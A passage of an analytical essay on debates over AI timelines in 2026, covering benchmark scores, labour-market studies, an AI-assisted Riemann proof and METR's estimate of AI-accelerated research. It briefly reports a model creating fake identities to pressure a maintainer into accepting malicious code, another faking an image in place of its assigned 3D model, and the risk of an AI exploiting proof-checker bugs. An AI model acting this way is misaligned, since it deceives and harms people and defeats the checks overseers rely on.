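By July 2026, Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November and reported a score of 41.3 percent, about twice the scores of its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Date | Best agent | Projects done as well as the professional |
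|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the increase comes from giving agents more help rather than from better models. By July, the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized the work and sent it back for changes. A real client could do the same, so the higher scores are still meaningful.

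This test separates missing ability from slow adoption better than any other figure here, because nobody has to persuade a manager, train staff or change a law before the agent starts. Slow adoption therefore can't explain why an agent failed 97.5 percent of the projects in 2025. Patel was right that the models of that year could not do most remote work, at least without help. But the same test suggests that models are quickly gaining the missing abilities, which weakens the case for long timelines based on their absence.

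A score of 41.3 percent doesn't mean that AI could take over 41.3 percent of remote jobs, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require teamwork or conversations with the client, and those whose results take months to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that tasks like the ones they included are too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to show that AI could replace a digital profession. On the other hand, the index compares agents' work with work that an experienced professional had already completed successfully, which a second freelancer probably wouldn't match every time either.

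The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that take professionals longer, so METR's time horizons don't apply to this kind of work. Agents can finish in minutes some illustrations that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe a short piece of music. We can't simply extend the software trend to estimate when AI will be able to do a month of an architect's work.

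### Has AI replaced freelancers?

Freelance work is also a good place to look for AI's effects on jobs, because a client can switch to AI on the next project without reorganizing anything. UCLA researchers Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7 percent in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. In those categories, hourly rates became a better predictor of whom clients hired, while education, experience and ratings became worse predictors. Clients may have cared less about skill because AI helped weaker freelancers produce acceptable work.

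A 7 percent fall after more than three years is small for a market with so few barriers to adoption. It would make sense if agents could not yet do most of the work, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index was still in the single digits when the study ended. That score has since risen tenfold, so demand should now fall much faster if missing ability was the main obstacle. If demand in the same categories barely changes over the next two years, something else must be keeping freelancers in work.

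Demand may also move to new kinds of work instead of disappearing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours than other projects. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, since somebody has to set up the agents and correct their work.

### What an agent's work costs

The price of tokens is still falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, lower than for the previous version. But tasks don't necessarily cost less as a result. If the price per token halves and an agent uses five times as many tokens because it plans, tests and revises its work, the task costs two and a half times as much as before.

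The cost is still trivial for many software tasks. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Fable 5.1 on programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a popular tool for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts, which cost $75 in total, or about $1.29 per success. A programmer paid $60 an hour earns that much in 77 seconds. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports an average cost of $2.03 for Opus 5 and $2.75 for Fable 5 on a broader set of test questions and tasks.

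Whole freelance projects cost far more. The Center for AI Safety let most agents spend up to $50 per project but raised the limit to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens were more expensive. Even $150 is much less than the average professional's fee of $633. But a client also pays for failed attempts. Suppose the client tries the agent first, spends the full $150, and hires a professional whenever the agent fails. The expected cost is then

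$150 + (1 − chance of success) × professional's fee.

The table uses the success rates of Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 and assumes that both have the same spending limit.

| Professional's fee | Expected cost at 15.8% success | Expected cost at 41.3% success |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $318 | $267 |
| $633 | $683 | $522 |
| $2,000 | $1,834 | $1,324 |

For the average project, trying Fable 5 first would have cost more than hiring a professional directly, while trying Fable 5.2 first saves about 18 percent. For the median project, which costs $200, the agent would have to succeed three times out of four to break even. A real client could save more if they tried the agent only on the kinds of work it usually does well, or because many attempts cost less than the limit. But the table's figures are calculated as if success were equally likely on cheap and expensive projects, which was not true of the earlier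 agents.

It also assumes that the client can recognize bad work for free. The judges took about 11 minutes per project, with the professional's finished version beside them. A client has no such version and can't yet rely on another AI to check the work. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 percent. In one case GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom instead of building the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show, and a client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it.

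Cost therefore depends heavily on ability. A modest rise in the success rate can turn an agent from a waste of money into a bargain even if token prices stay the same, and adoption may then jump. So high cost alone is a poor reason to expect decades of delay. Most companies also don't consider cost their main problem now. IDM reports that about 20 percent of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs, including tokens, limited their use of AI.

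According to Marcus, the leading AI companies had hardly ever made a profit by November 2026. Their losses don't show whether current customers are satisfied, because a company can earn money on every answer it sells and still lose money overall by developing the next model. For example, if a company sells $10 billion of AI services that cost $6 billion to run, and spends $10 billion on training, it loses $6 billion. That loss shows that investors expect more from future models.

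Revenue is more informative. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reports that the company's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Revenue roughly tripled each year but was still tiny compared with the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn. Patel inferred from this gap that AI lacked important abilities. The growth doesn't settle whether he was right, because better models and wider adoption would both raise revenue.

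### Jobs for young workers

Studies of employment disagree about whether AI has begun to replace employees. Three economists at Stanford, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers in general. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not noticeably fallen. A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics described in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young Canadians were finding fewer jobs even in occupations with little exposure to AI.

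The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the French and American studies. ChatGPT appeared while interest rates were rising and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. When companies stop hiring for any reason, young people suffer most because they are looking for their first jobs. The French and American studies partly address this by comparing occupations exposed to AI with others, but the exposed occupations include many of the technology jobs that were shrinking anyway. AI probably explains some of the gap, but these studies don't establish how much.

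Employers report fewer job cuts from AI than they had predicted. In 2025, 32 percent of McKinsey's survey respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce within a year. A year later, only 14 percent said it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Yet 39 percent now expect cuts over the next year. The failed forecast is a good reason to discount the new one, but AI models are also much better than they were in 2025.

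Even a clear effect on young workers would fit both explanations, slow adoption and missing abilities. If adoption is slow, hiring should change first, because leaving a junior position empty is easier than dismissing experienced staff. Junior jobs should also go first if AI lacks important abilities, because they contain more of the simple, well-documented tasks that AI can do. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether experienced workers remain because companies have been slow to replace them or because AI can't do their work.

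### The productivity J-curve

The same uncertainty affects official productivity statistics, which may even fall while a new technology is succeeding. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain that companies have to redesign their work, retrain staff and write new software before a major technology pays off. This work is an investment, much like building a factory, but most of it isn't counted as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, in the shape of a J.

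Suppose an insurer has 100 adjusters who settle 100,000 claims a year. It takes ten of them off claims for a year to rebuild the process around an AI agent. The other 90 settle 90,000 claims, so output per worker falls by 10 percent. Two years later, the same 100 people settle 130,000 claims with the agent's help, and output per worker is 30 percent higher than at the start. In the first year the company also produced a better way to handle claims, but the statistics leave this out and so understate productivity growth. Later they overstate it, because they attribute the extra claims to that year's workers and leave out the earlier investment that made them possible.

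AI's early effects on a whole economy would be hard to detect even without this problem. A 1.5 percent gain in national productivity, well above what Narayanan and Kapoor's figures for hours of use implied in 2024, would add less than 0.4 of a percentage point a year if spread over four years. Official estimates of quarterly productivity growth often swing by several percentage points, and statisticians later revise them. A single quarter's figure is therefore no proof that AI has begun to transform the economy or that it has failed.

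The J-curve is a good reason not to treat flat profits as evidence that AI doesn't work, but people can also use it to excuse almost any disappointing result. A company that wastes a year on a useless AI project has the same low productivity as one that is building something valuable, and both can say that the benefits will come later. Testing the theory takes time. If it is right, companies that reorganized around AI in 2024 and 2025 should pull clearly ahead of similar companies that did not within a few years, even without a better model. If they pull ahead only when a more capable model arrives, then they were held back mainly by the earlier models' limited abilities.

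## Late 2026: Major proofs, faster AI research and the skeptics' replies

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Two weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Skeptics had to explain why such results would not carry over to the rest of the economy. The evidence from business was less clear, and it may take years to learn whether companies that reorganized around AI in 2024 and 2025 will pull ahead of the rest.

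### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. In its simplest form, it concerns how many prime numbers there are up to a number n. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), we can estimate this by treating each number x as having a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. The hypothesis says that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of n. Up to a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is off by about 38,000. AI had already proved a weaker version in October, in which the error grows no faster than roughly n to the power 7/8 instead of 1/2.

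The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of the work in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge thought of combining two approaches in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the full-scale problem that most resembled it. After that, he writes, Claude repeatedly left him in awe and "far outpaced" him near the end. Among other things, it suggested chaining together an enormous number of theta lifts, an operation from number theory, with the chain's length growing as the square root of the problem's size. Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16, when he and Claude finished a proof of a broader statement, the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

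The proof fills 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Nobody could check a proof that long by reading it, but with Lean, people only have to confirm that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing extra. Aaronson warned that Lean has had bugs, some of which once let people prove that 0 equals 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws. But nobody had ever had to retract an AI result that Lean had checked, while several unchecked ones had turned out to be wrong. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library then verified the proof. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to turn it into something people can understand.

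A week before the announcement, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many of them rarely update their forecasts, so the 2035 date makes them look more wrong than they were, but they still missed by more than the Olympiad forecasts of 2022 did.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus answered two days later in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026). He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave reasons not to expect much from it outside mathematics.

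Marcus first pointed to the role of Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician with expertise in AI, who steered the work for months. He thinks current AI could not have found the proof on its own, and that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed Alpöge.

Marcus also argued that mathematics has resources that other fields lack. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics that hundreds or thousands of people built over several years. Mathlib is presumably of little use in biology, business or robotics, and few results in those fields can be checked the way a proof can. He compared the moment to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov and many people wrote that this would change the world, which it didn't. Marcus ended with two familiar complaints, that AI is not trustworthy enough for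 many uses and does not earn enough to justify the investment in it.

| Marcus's argument | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI needed an expert's guidance | Capability | AI proves a comparable theorem without a mathematician steering it |
| AI needed Lean and mathlib | Capability | AI achieves comparable results in a field with no automatic checker |
| The methods will transfer poorly | Capability | Models trained on proofs get much better at contracts or biology too |
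| AI is not trustworthy enough | Reliability | Organizations let AI work unchecked where mistakes are costly |
| AI does not earn enough | Economic | AI companies make lasting profits |

So Marcus kept his argument about missing abilities instead of replacing it with an economic one. Three of his five points are still claims about what AI can't do, though much narrower than his earlier ones. In 2020 he argued that a language model could not keep track of trophies on a table, whereas in 2026 he argued that one could not prove the Riemann hypothesis without an expert, a proof checker and a large library.

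Marcus can fairly take some credit for the role of Lean. Lean manipulates symbols according to fixed rules, and he had recommended combining such systems with neural networks since at least 2020. But Lean's role also shows why his diagnosis was never a good reason to expect long timelines. If language models lacked a mechanism for exact reasoning, engineers were able to supply one by connecting them to an existing program.

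The need for guidance is an even weaker reason to expect a long delay. Alpöge chose the direction, but a human colleague who contributed as much as Claude would be considered a brilliant mathematician. Models also need less and less guidance. If one expert with an AI can do in six weeks what generations of mathematicians could not, AI can have a large effect on research long before it can work alone.

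The comparison with Deep Blue is partly right, since proving a theorem about primes may not help anyone do other work, just as playing chess well didn't. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and complete freelance projects. Marcus added that, as far as he had heard, the proof contained no new techniques. Alpöge disagrees and describes some of the ideas behind it as new and "shocking". We'll know more once mathematicians have worked through the argument.

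### What an automatic checker changes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he said includes making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had produced a huge quantity of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is not ready for a weapon, although the same process might soon produce uranium that is. Yudkowsky also thought that earlier proofs might have concerned problems that happened to be easy for AI, but that the Riemann hypothesis was harder to dismiss in that way because people had named it in advance as a warning sign.

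A checker lets people get dependable results from a very unreliable model. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a correct proof, and its attempts are independent. In 3,000 attempts, it has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the checker will find it. Without a checker, someone would have to pick out about three correct proofs from 3,000 plausible ones. A checker also helps with training, because a model can attempt millions of problems and reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever led to success.

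Marcus and Yudkowsky both think that recent methods work best where people can test the result automatically. They disagree about how much important work, especially in AI research, fits that description. Much AI research does seem testable, since researchers can measure whether a new training method makes a model better at a set of problems or whether a program runs faster.

But Yudkowsky's phrase covers tests with very different costs. Making 3,000 attempts costs $3,000 at $1 each, but $3 billion if each attempt requires a $1 million training run. Researchers can often test an idea on a small model first, though what works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one. They also have to decide which ideas are worth testing, and no program can check that decision. AI research therefore falls between mathematics and the kinds of work Marcus has in mind.

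### Results outside mathematics

On the day Alpöge announced the proof, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that AI was rapidly getting better at tasks relevant to AI research. The existing estimate that time horizons double about every four months, or grow eightfold a year, also seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons wrong by more than a factor of two in either direction.

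METR also added tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

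These results support Marcus's narrower claim about current models, but give less support to the idea that the weakness will last. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models of a year ago, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from these ratings. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish, so skeptics and optimists may both go on for years without data that could prove them wrong.

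The best evidence that ordinary work is different comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares data from OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's results. The extrapolation gives the best models of September an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the difference arises because other companies had better models. When Naam compares the same models, the gaps are 33-fold and 41-fold.

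Some of the remaining gap may come from assignments that nobody could complete, which is one of the objections Naam discusses. Suppose that 15 percent of employees' requests are impossible. An agent would then have to complete 94 percent of the possible ones to succeed 80 percent of the time overall. Under Ord's half-life model, this alone would make its 80 percent horizon almost four times shorter, but that would explain only part of a 33-fold gap.

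If horizons for real work also doubled every four months, they would grow 33-fold and reach the extrapolated level in about 20 months. Naam doubts that they are growing that fast. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolation predicted. Four months of data from one company can't settle the matter, but if the gap keeps widening, progress on benchmarks will be a poor guide to when AI can do most jobs.

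### Narayanan's "unless and until"

Narayanan had addressed the possibility of faster AI research in July, in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says that AI is a transformative technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and that he and Kapoor are "not AI skeptics". He argues that their framework is the right way to think about AI's effects "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. He and Kapoor had made this concession in a footnote in 2025, but now it was part of his main argument.

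The condition limits who can use the framework to forecast the next 25 years. Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement is very unlikely before 2050 can, but someone who gives it even odds by 2030 can't, because they see a 50% chance that the framework won't apply. The framework can't be used to settle which of them is right, since it is a theory of how inventions spread and is little help in predicting how soon researchers will invent something.

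Narayanan also argues that no milestone a company could reach in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. This is probably true, even if recursive self-improvement happens. The day after a company built an AI that could do any research, hospitals would still have the same contracts, builders would still have the same tools, and there would not be enough chips to replace most workers. But the claim is compatible with a wide range of outcomes. It would hold even if most jobs disappeared over eight years, which would be several times faster than the electrification of factories.

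He expects the jobs of the future to be radically different, and imagines people and AI together achieving a kind of "co-superintelligence". He therefore advises people to build skills that complement AI. Those who instead hurry to build wealth because they expect AI to replace them could waste what he calls perhaps the best time in history to learn. The advice may be sensible, but it doesn't affect how likely either future is.

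### Why AI research avoids most barriers to diffusion

An AI company that uses its own models for research skips most of the steps that slow ordinary adoption. The table compares such a company with the insurer from the earlier example.

| Obstacle | Insurer that wants an agent to settle claims | AI company that wants to automate its research |
|---|---|---|
| Access | It waits for a model to go on sale | It can use a new model months before anyone else |
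| Integration | The model has to work with an old claims database | The company wrote most of the software and can change it |
| Staff | Managers and adjusters may not want the agent | Many users helped build the model and know its weaknesses |
| Mistakes | A wrong refusal harms a customer | Most failed experiments waste only time and computing |
| Law | A regulator may require a person to sign | Few experiments need outside approval |
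| Scale | Thousands of firms must adopt AI to affect national output | One company's progress can change what everyone can buy |

AI companies can also use far more AI than their customers do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that these companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users have. Statistics on how often accountants use chatbots are therefore almost useless for measuring how quickly AI is changing AI research.

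Some barriers remain. Large experiments need chips, and training a big model takes weeks or months however clever the researchers are. People still have to choose research directions, which takes the kind of judgment METR found weak in AI systems. Ideas may also become harder to find, as in the growth model discussed earlier.

AI companies pay for their chips with revenue from customers and money from investors who expect much more revenue later. If adoption were disappointing enough to frighten those investors, the companies would have to run fewer experiments. Marcus's complaint about profits is therefore more useful as an argument about funding than as evidence of what the models can do. But a company with enough customers or sufficiently patient investors can keep going even if hospitals and insurers haven't been transformed.

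### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and held about 15 interviews with staff.

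METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

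When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the recent gain look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic's progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would have made it about 1.7 times faster than that. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply to Patel appeared earlier, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

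Outsiders can't check most of this. METR states that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers go faster. That reason is plausible given the report's subject, but readers have to trust METR's judgment. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose access to AI companies if it criticized redactions.

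The redactions also make the most worrying conclusion hard to judge. Mowshowitz writes that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from speeding up further. Because Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks, outside readers can't tell whether METR had good evidence against bottlenecks or simply failed to find them.

Anthropic's own public statements had been more reassuring. In a document published in August, it acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just under two, though Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty, but many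 readers of the public version must have pictured a much smaller number.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

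A doubled pace is not yet recursive self-improvement. Progress becomes explosive only if each improvement speeds up the next. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, ten years of progress would take five. If it doubled every year, reaching 2, 4 and then 8 times the old rate, the same progress would take two and a half years. METR's estimate is consistent with either path. Its figures also concern benchmark scores, and METR considers the link between those scores and broader abilities uncertain.

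### How close is recursive self-improvement?

METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" and thought such contributions might come soon.

This counts against a simple reading of Yudkowsky's claim. Researchers can test whether a new training method works, yet AI still needed their help with the most important advances. The cost of testing may be part of the reason, since a few thousand dollars can pay for an enormous number of attempts at a short proof but only a few serious training experiments.

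AI can still greatly speed up research without making such advances alone, because researchers spend much of their time writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks. METR's pilot with Fable 5 measured this kind of help, but the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. If choosing what to try took a fifth of researchers' time and AI took over everything else, the same people could work at most five times as fast. To go beyond that, AI would have to make those choices too, or help people make them more quickly.

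Some forecasters think this will happen soon. According to Naam, the leaders of the AI Futures Project still project a singularity before long in their recent updates. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also cites Benjamin Todd, who extended a trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude might lead research there by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

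Mowshowitz writes that METR's report moved many people toward shorter timelines. But the report covers only Anthropic, and if AI accounted for less of the company's recent progress than METR thinks, everyone who relied on the report would be wrong for the same reason. Todd's extrapolation also uses Anthropic's data, so it adds little independent support, and Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google point the other way. Still, the report is evidence about how much AI is speeding up AI research, the process that matters most to the case for short timelines, and slow adoption elsewhere does not rebut it.

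### Slow adoption and dangerous abilities

How quickly ordinary firms adopt AI affects when some dangers arrive. AI can't cause mass unemployment until employers use it widely, and hospitals can't become dependent on it until they install it. Slow adoption could also delay the development of dangerous abilities by leaving less money for research.

Apart from its effect on funding, slow adoption is very weak evidence of when AI will first be able to design a weapon, break into well-defended computers or deceive the people in charge of it. A system can have such an ability while only its developers use it. Bot Mutiny describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to press the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but the incident shows that a model may affect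 strangers before most companies have decided how to use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a dangerous ability does not necessarily lead to a disaster. An attacker still needs access to the model, and a weapon may require materials, equipment and skilled people. These barriers could protect against some dangers for a long time, but they are weakest against attacks that need only a computer.

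Slow adoption could even make such attacks more damaging. A criminal can try a new model on the day it becomes available, while a hospital may need a budget, a contract and months of testing before it uses AI to find weaknesses in its own software. The same delays that give the attacker a head start also explain why the hospital's productivity has barely changed.

An economist can therefore expect growth of 2.5 percent a year and still think that AI will have catastrophic abilities by 2028. The growth forecast would not reveal the danger in time, because a model available only inside its laboratory adds almost nothing to national output.

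## Does the shift concede the original arguments?

By late 2026, some of the best-known skeptics accepted that AI might soon do extraordinary things but still expected it to change the economy slowly. Readers who remember the essays of 2020 may suspect that these skeptics lost one argument and moved to another. To judge whether that is fair, we need to know who made each claim and when, and whether their forecasts changed along with their reasons.

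### Retreat or discovery

It is easy to argue that skeptics have been retreating. In 2020 the reason to expect long timelines was that language models could not keep track of objects, such as trophies on a table. By 2022 it was that making models larger would stop improving them, by 2023 that customers would not pay for models that made so many mistakes, and by 2025 that companies would take decades to adopt AI. Whenever one reason weakened, another took its place, and the conclusion stayed the same. If people keep a belief after several of their reasons for it have weakened, those reasons probably weren't why they held it, and the latest reason may not be either.

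If so, we should give little weight to the fact that skeptics now find slow diffusion convincing. Suppose an economist would endorse the diffusion argument 80 percent of the time if change will be slow, and 20 percent of the time if it won't. The endorsement should then multiply our odds of slow change by four. We learn nothing from the endorsement of a commentator who would have found some argument for long timelines whatever happened. But this affects only how much we should trust people's judgment. Anyone can check the weak-links calculation, and it is no less correct if the person presenting it chose the conclusion first.

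The opposing case is that people on both sides had mistakenly treated a few impressive abilities as signs that a machine could do most jobs, and that skeptics discovered the mistake along with nearly everyone else. Some researchers once thought that only a generally intelligent machine could play chess better than any person, and Deep Blue proved them wrong. Patel, looking back after Gemini 3, admitted to a similar mistake about knowledge work. By 2025, models could pass professional exams but still earned little, so employers must have been paying for something that the exams left out. On this view, ability was always necessary for transformative AI but never sufficient, and a good researcher would look for what else was needed.

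Both accounts explain why the reasons changed, but they differ on how the forecast dates should have changed. A skeptic might have predicted in 2020 that AI would need 40 years to gain the necessary abilities and that firms would need another 20 to adopt it, putting transformative AI in 2080. If the abilities arrive in 2026, the forecast should move to 2046. A skeptic who still says 2080 has raised the adoption estimate from 20 years to 54 without saying so.

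A skeptic who forgot about adoption in 2020 and predicted 2060 should also say 2046 after learning that the abilities have arrived and that adoption takes 20 years. The date would stay at 2060 only if adoption happened to take 34 years, which is how much earlier than predicted the abilities arrived. So even a skeptic who honestly overlooked adoption should usually change the date.

### Changed minds and changed speakers

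The story of retreat combines claims by different people, so the debate could have changed a great deal without anyone in it changing their mind. Marcus made the claims about trophies, larger models and customers, and Narayanan and Kapoor made the one about decades of adoption.

Suppose that in 2020 eight writers doubt AI's abilities, two economists expect slow growth, and each of the ten publishes ten articles. The economic argument appears in 20 percent of the articles. By 2026 the first group's examples are out of date, so they publish only two articles each, while the economists are in demand and publish 20 each. The economic argument's share rises to 71 percent, although none of the ten people has changed their mind.

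Much of the real change was in which arguments got attention and who used them. Quiggin was writing about cheap computing in 2005, and Aghion and his colleagues modeled AI's bottlenecks in 2017. Their arguments attracted more attention once AI models were good enough for people to wonder why growth had not sped up. Skeptics of AI's abilities also began to quote economists, which didn't require them to give up their original arguments. In December 2024, for example, Marcus complained that optimists were ignoring Acemoglu's views.

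Some skeptics haven't changed their argument. In September 2026, after AI had begun to solve famous problems in mathematics, the computer scientist Cal Newport summarized his position in three points in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. The first was a claim about ability, that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI.

In *Why I am Still Skeptical about AGI by 2030* (May 2025), the cognitive science researcher James Fodor argued that high benchmark scores don't show general reasoning. He also argued that unreliability and slow-moving organizations would spread AI's effects over decades. He held both arguments at once, so neither replaced the other. But some of his evidence about ability soon became outdated. He cited a test on new mathematics problems in which the best model scored 25 percent and all the others less than 5. Within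 three months, AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Some linguists likewise still deny that language models understand language, and regard the models' fluent text as a feat of engineering. They don't define understanding by success at tasks, so higher test scores are unlikely to persuade them, and their view implies little about timelines. An insurer can use an agent that pays the right claims whether or not it understands the policy in the linguists' sense.

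### Four tests

When one person's argument does change, four questions help to distinguish a retreat from a discovery:

- Did the person make the newer claim before the older one failed? If so, it can't be an excuse invented afterward.
- Does the newer claim stand without the older one? If not, the person has only restated the claim that failed.
- Does the newer claim name an observation and a date that would refute it? If not, its survival tells us little.
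- Did the expected date move when the reasons did? If not, the reasons may never have determined the date.

Someone can fail the first test and still be right, because people often notice a missing condition only after a prediction turns out wrong. The last two tests matter more for deciding how much to rely on a person's forecast.

| Person | Made before the older claim failed? | Stands without the older claim? | Names a refuting observation and date? | Did the expected date move? |
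|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Mostly | Partly | No | He gave no date |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes | Yes, unless AI automates AI research | Observations, but no date | No |
| Acemoglu | He had no older claim of this kind | Yes, but it depends on what AI could do in 2023 | Yes | Unclear |
| Patel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a later date |

#### Marcus

The timing of Marcus's warnings counts in his favor. He warned about errors in unfamiliar situations by 1998, long before language models. He warned about revenue in August 2023, after newer models could handle many of his examples from 2020, but almost two years before the Olympiad result. He also lists seven economic predictions from March 2024.

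Marcus deserves particular credit for one of his claims about ability. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he points out that he predicted in 2024, before the major proofs, that methods relying on formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields. METR's results on work that requires judgment support that prediction so far.

His economic argument is only partly independent of the older one. The part about competition is independent, but the prediction that customers won't pay for unreliable answers is a milder version of his claim that something is missing. Both would fail if models stopped making serious mistakes.

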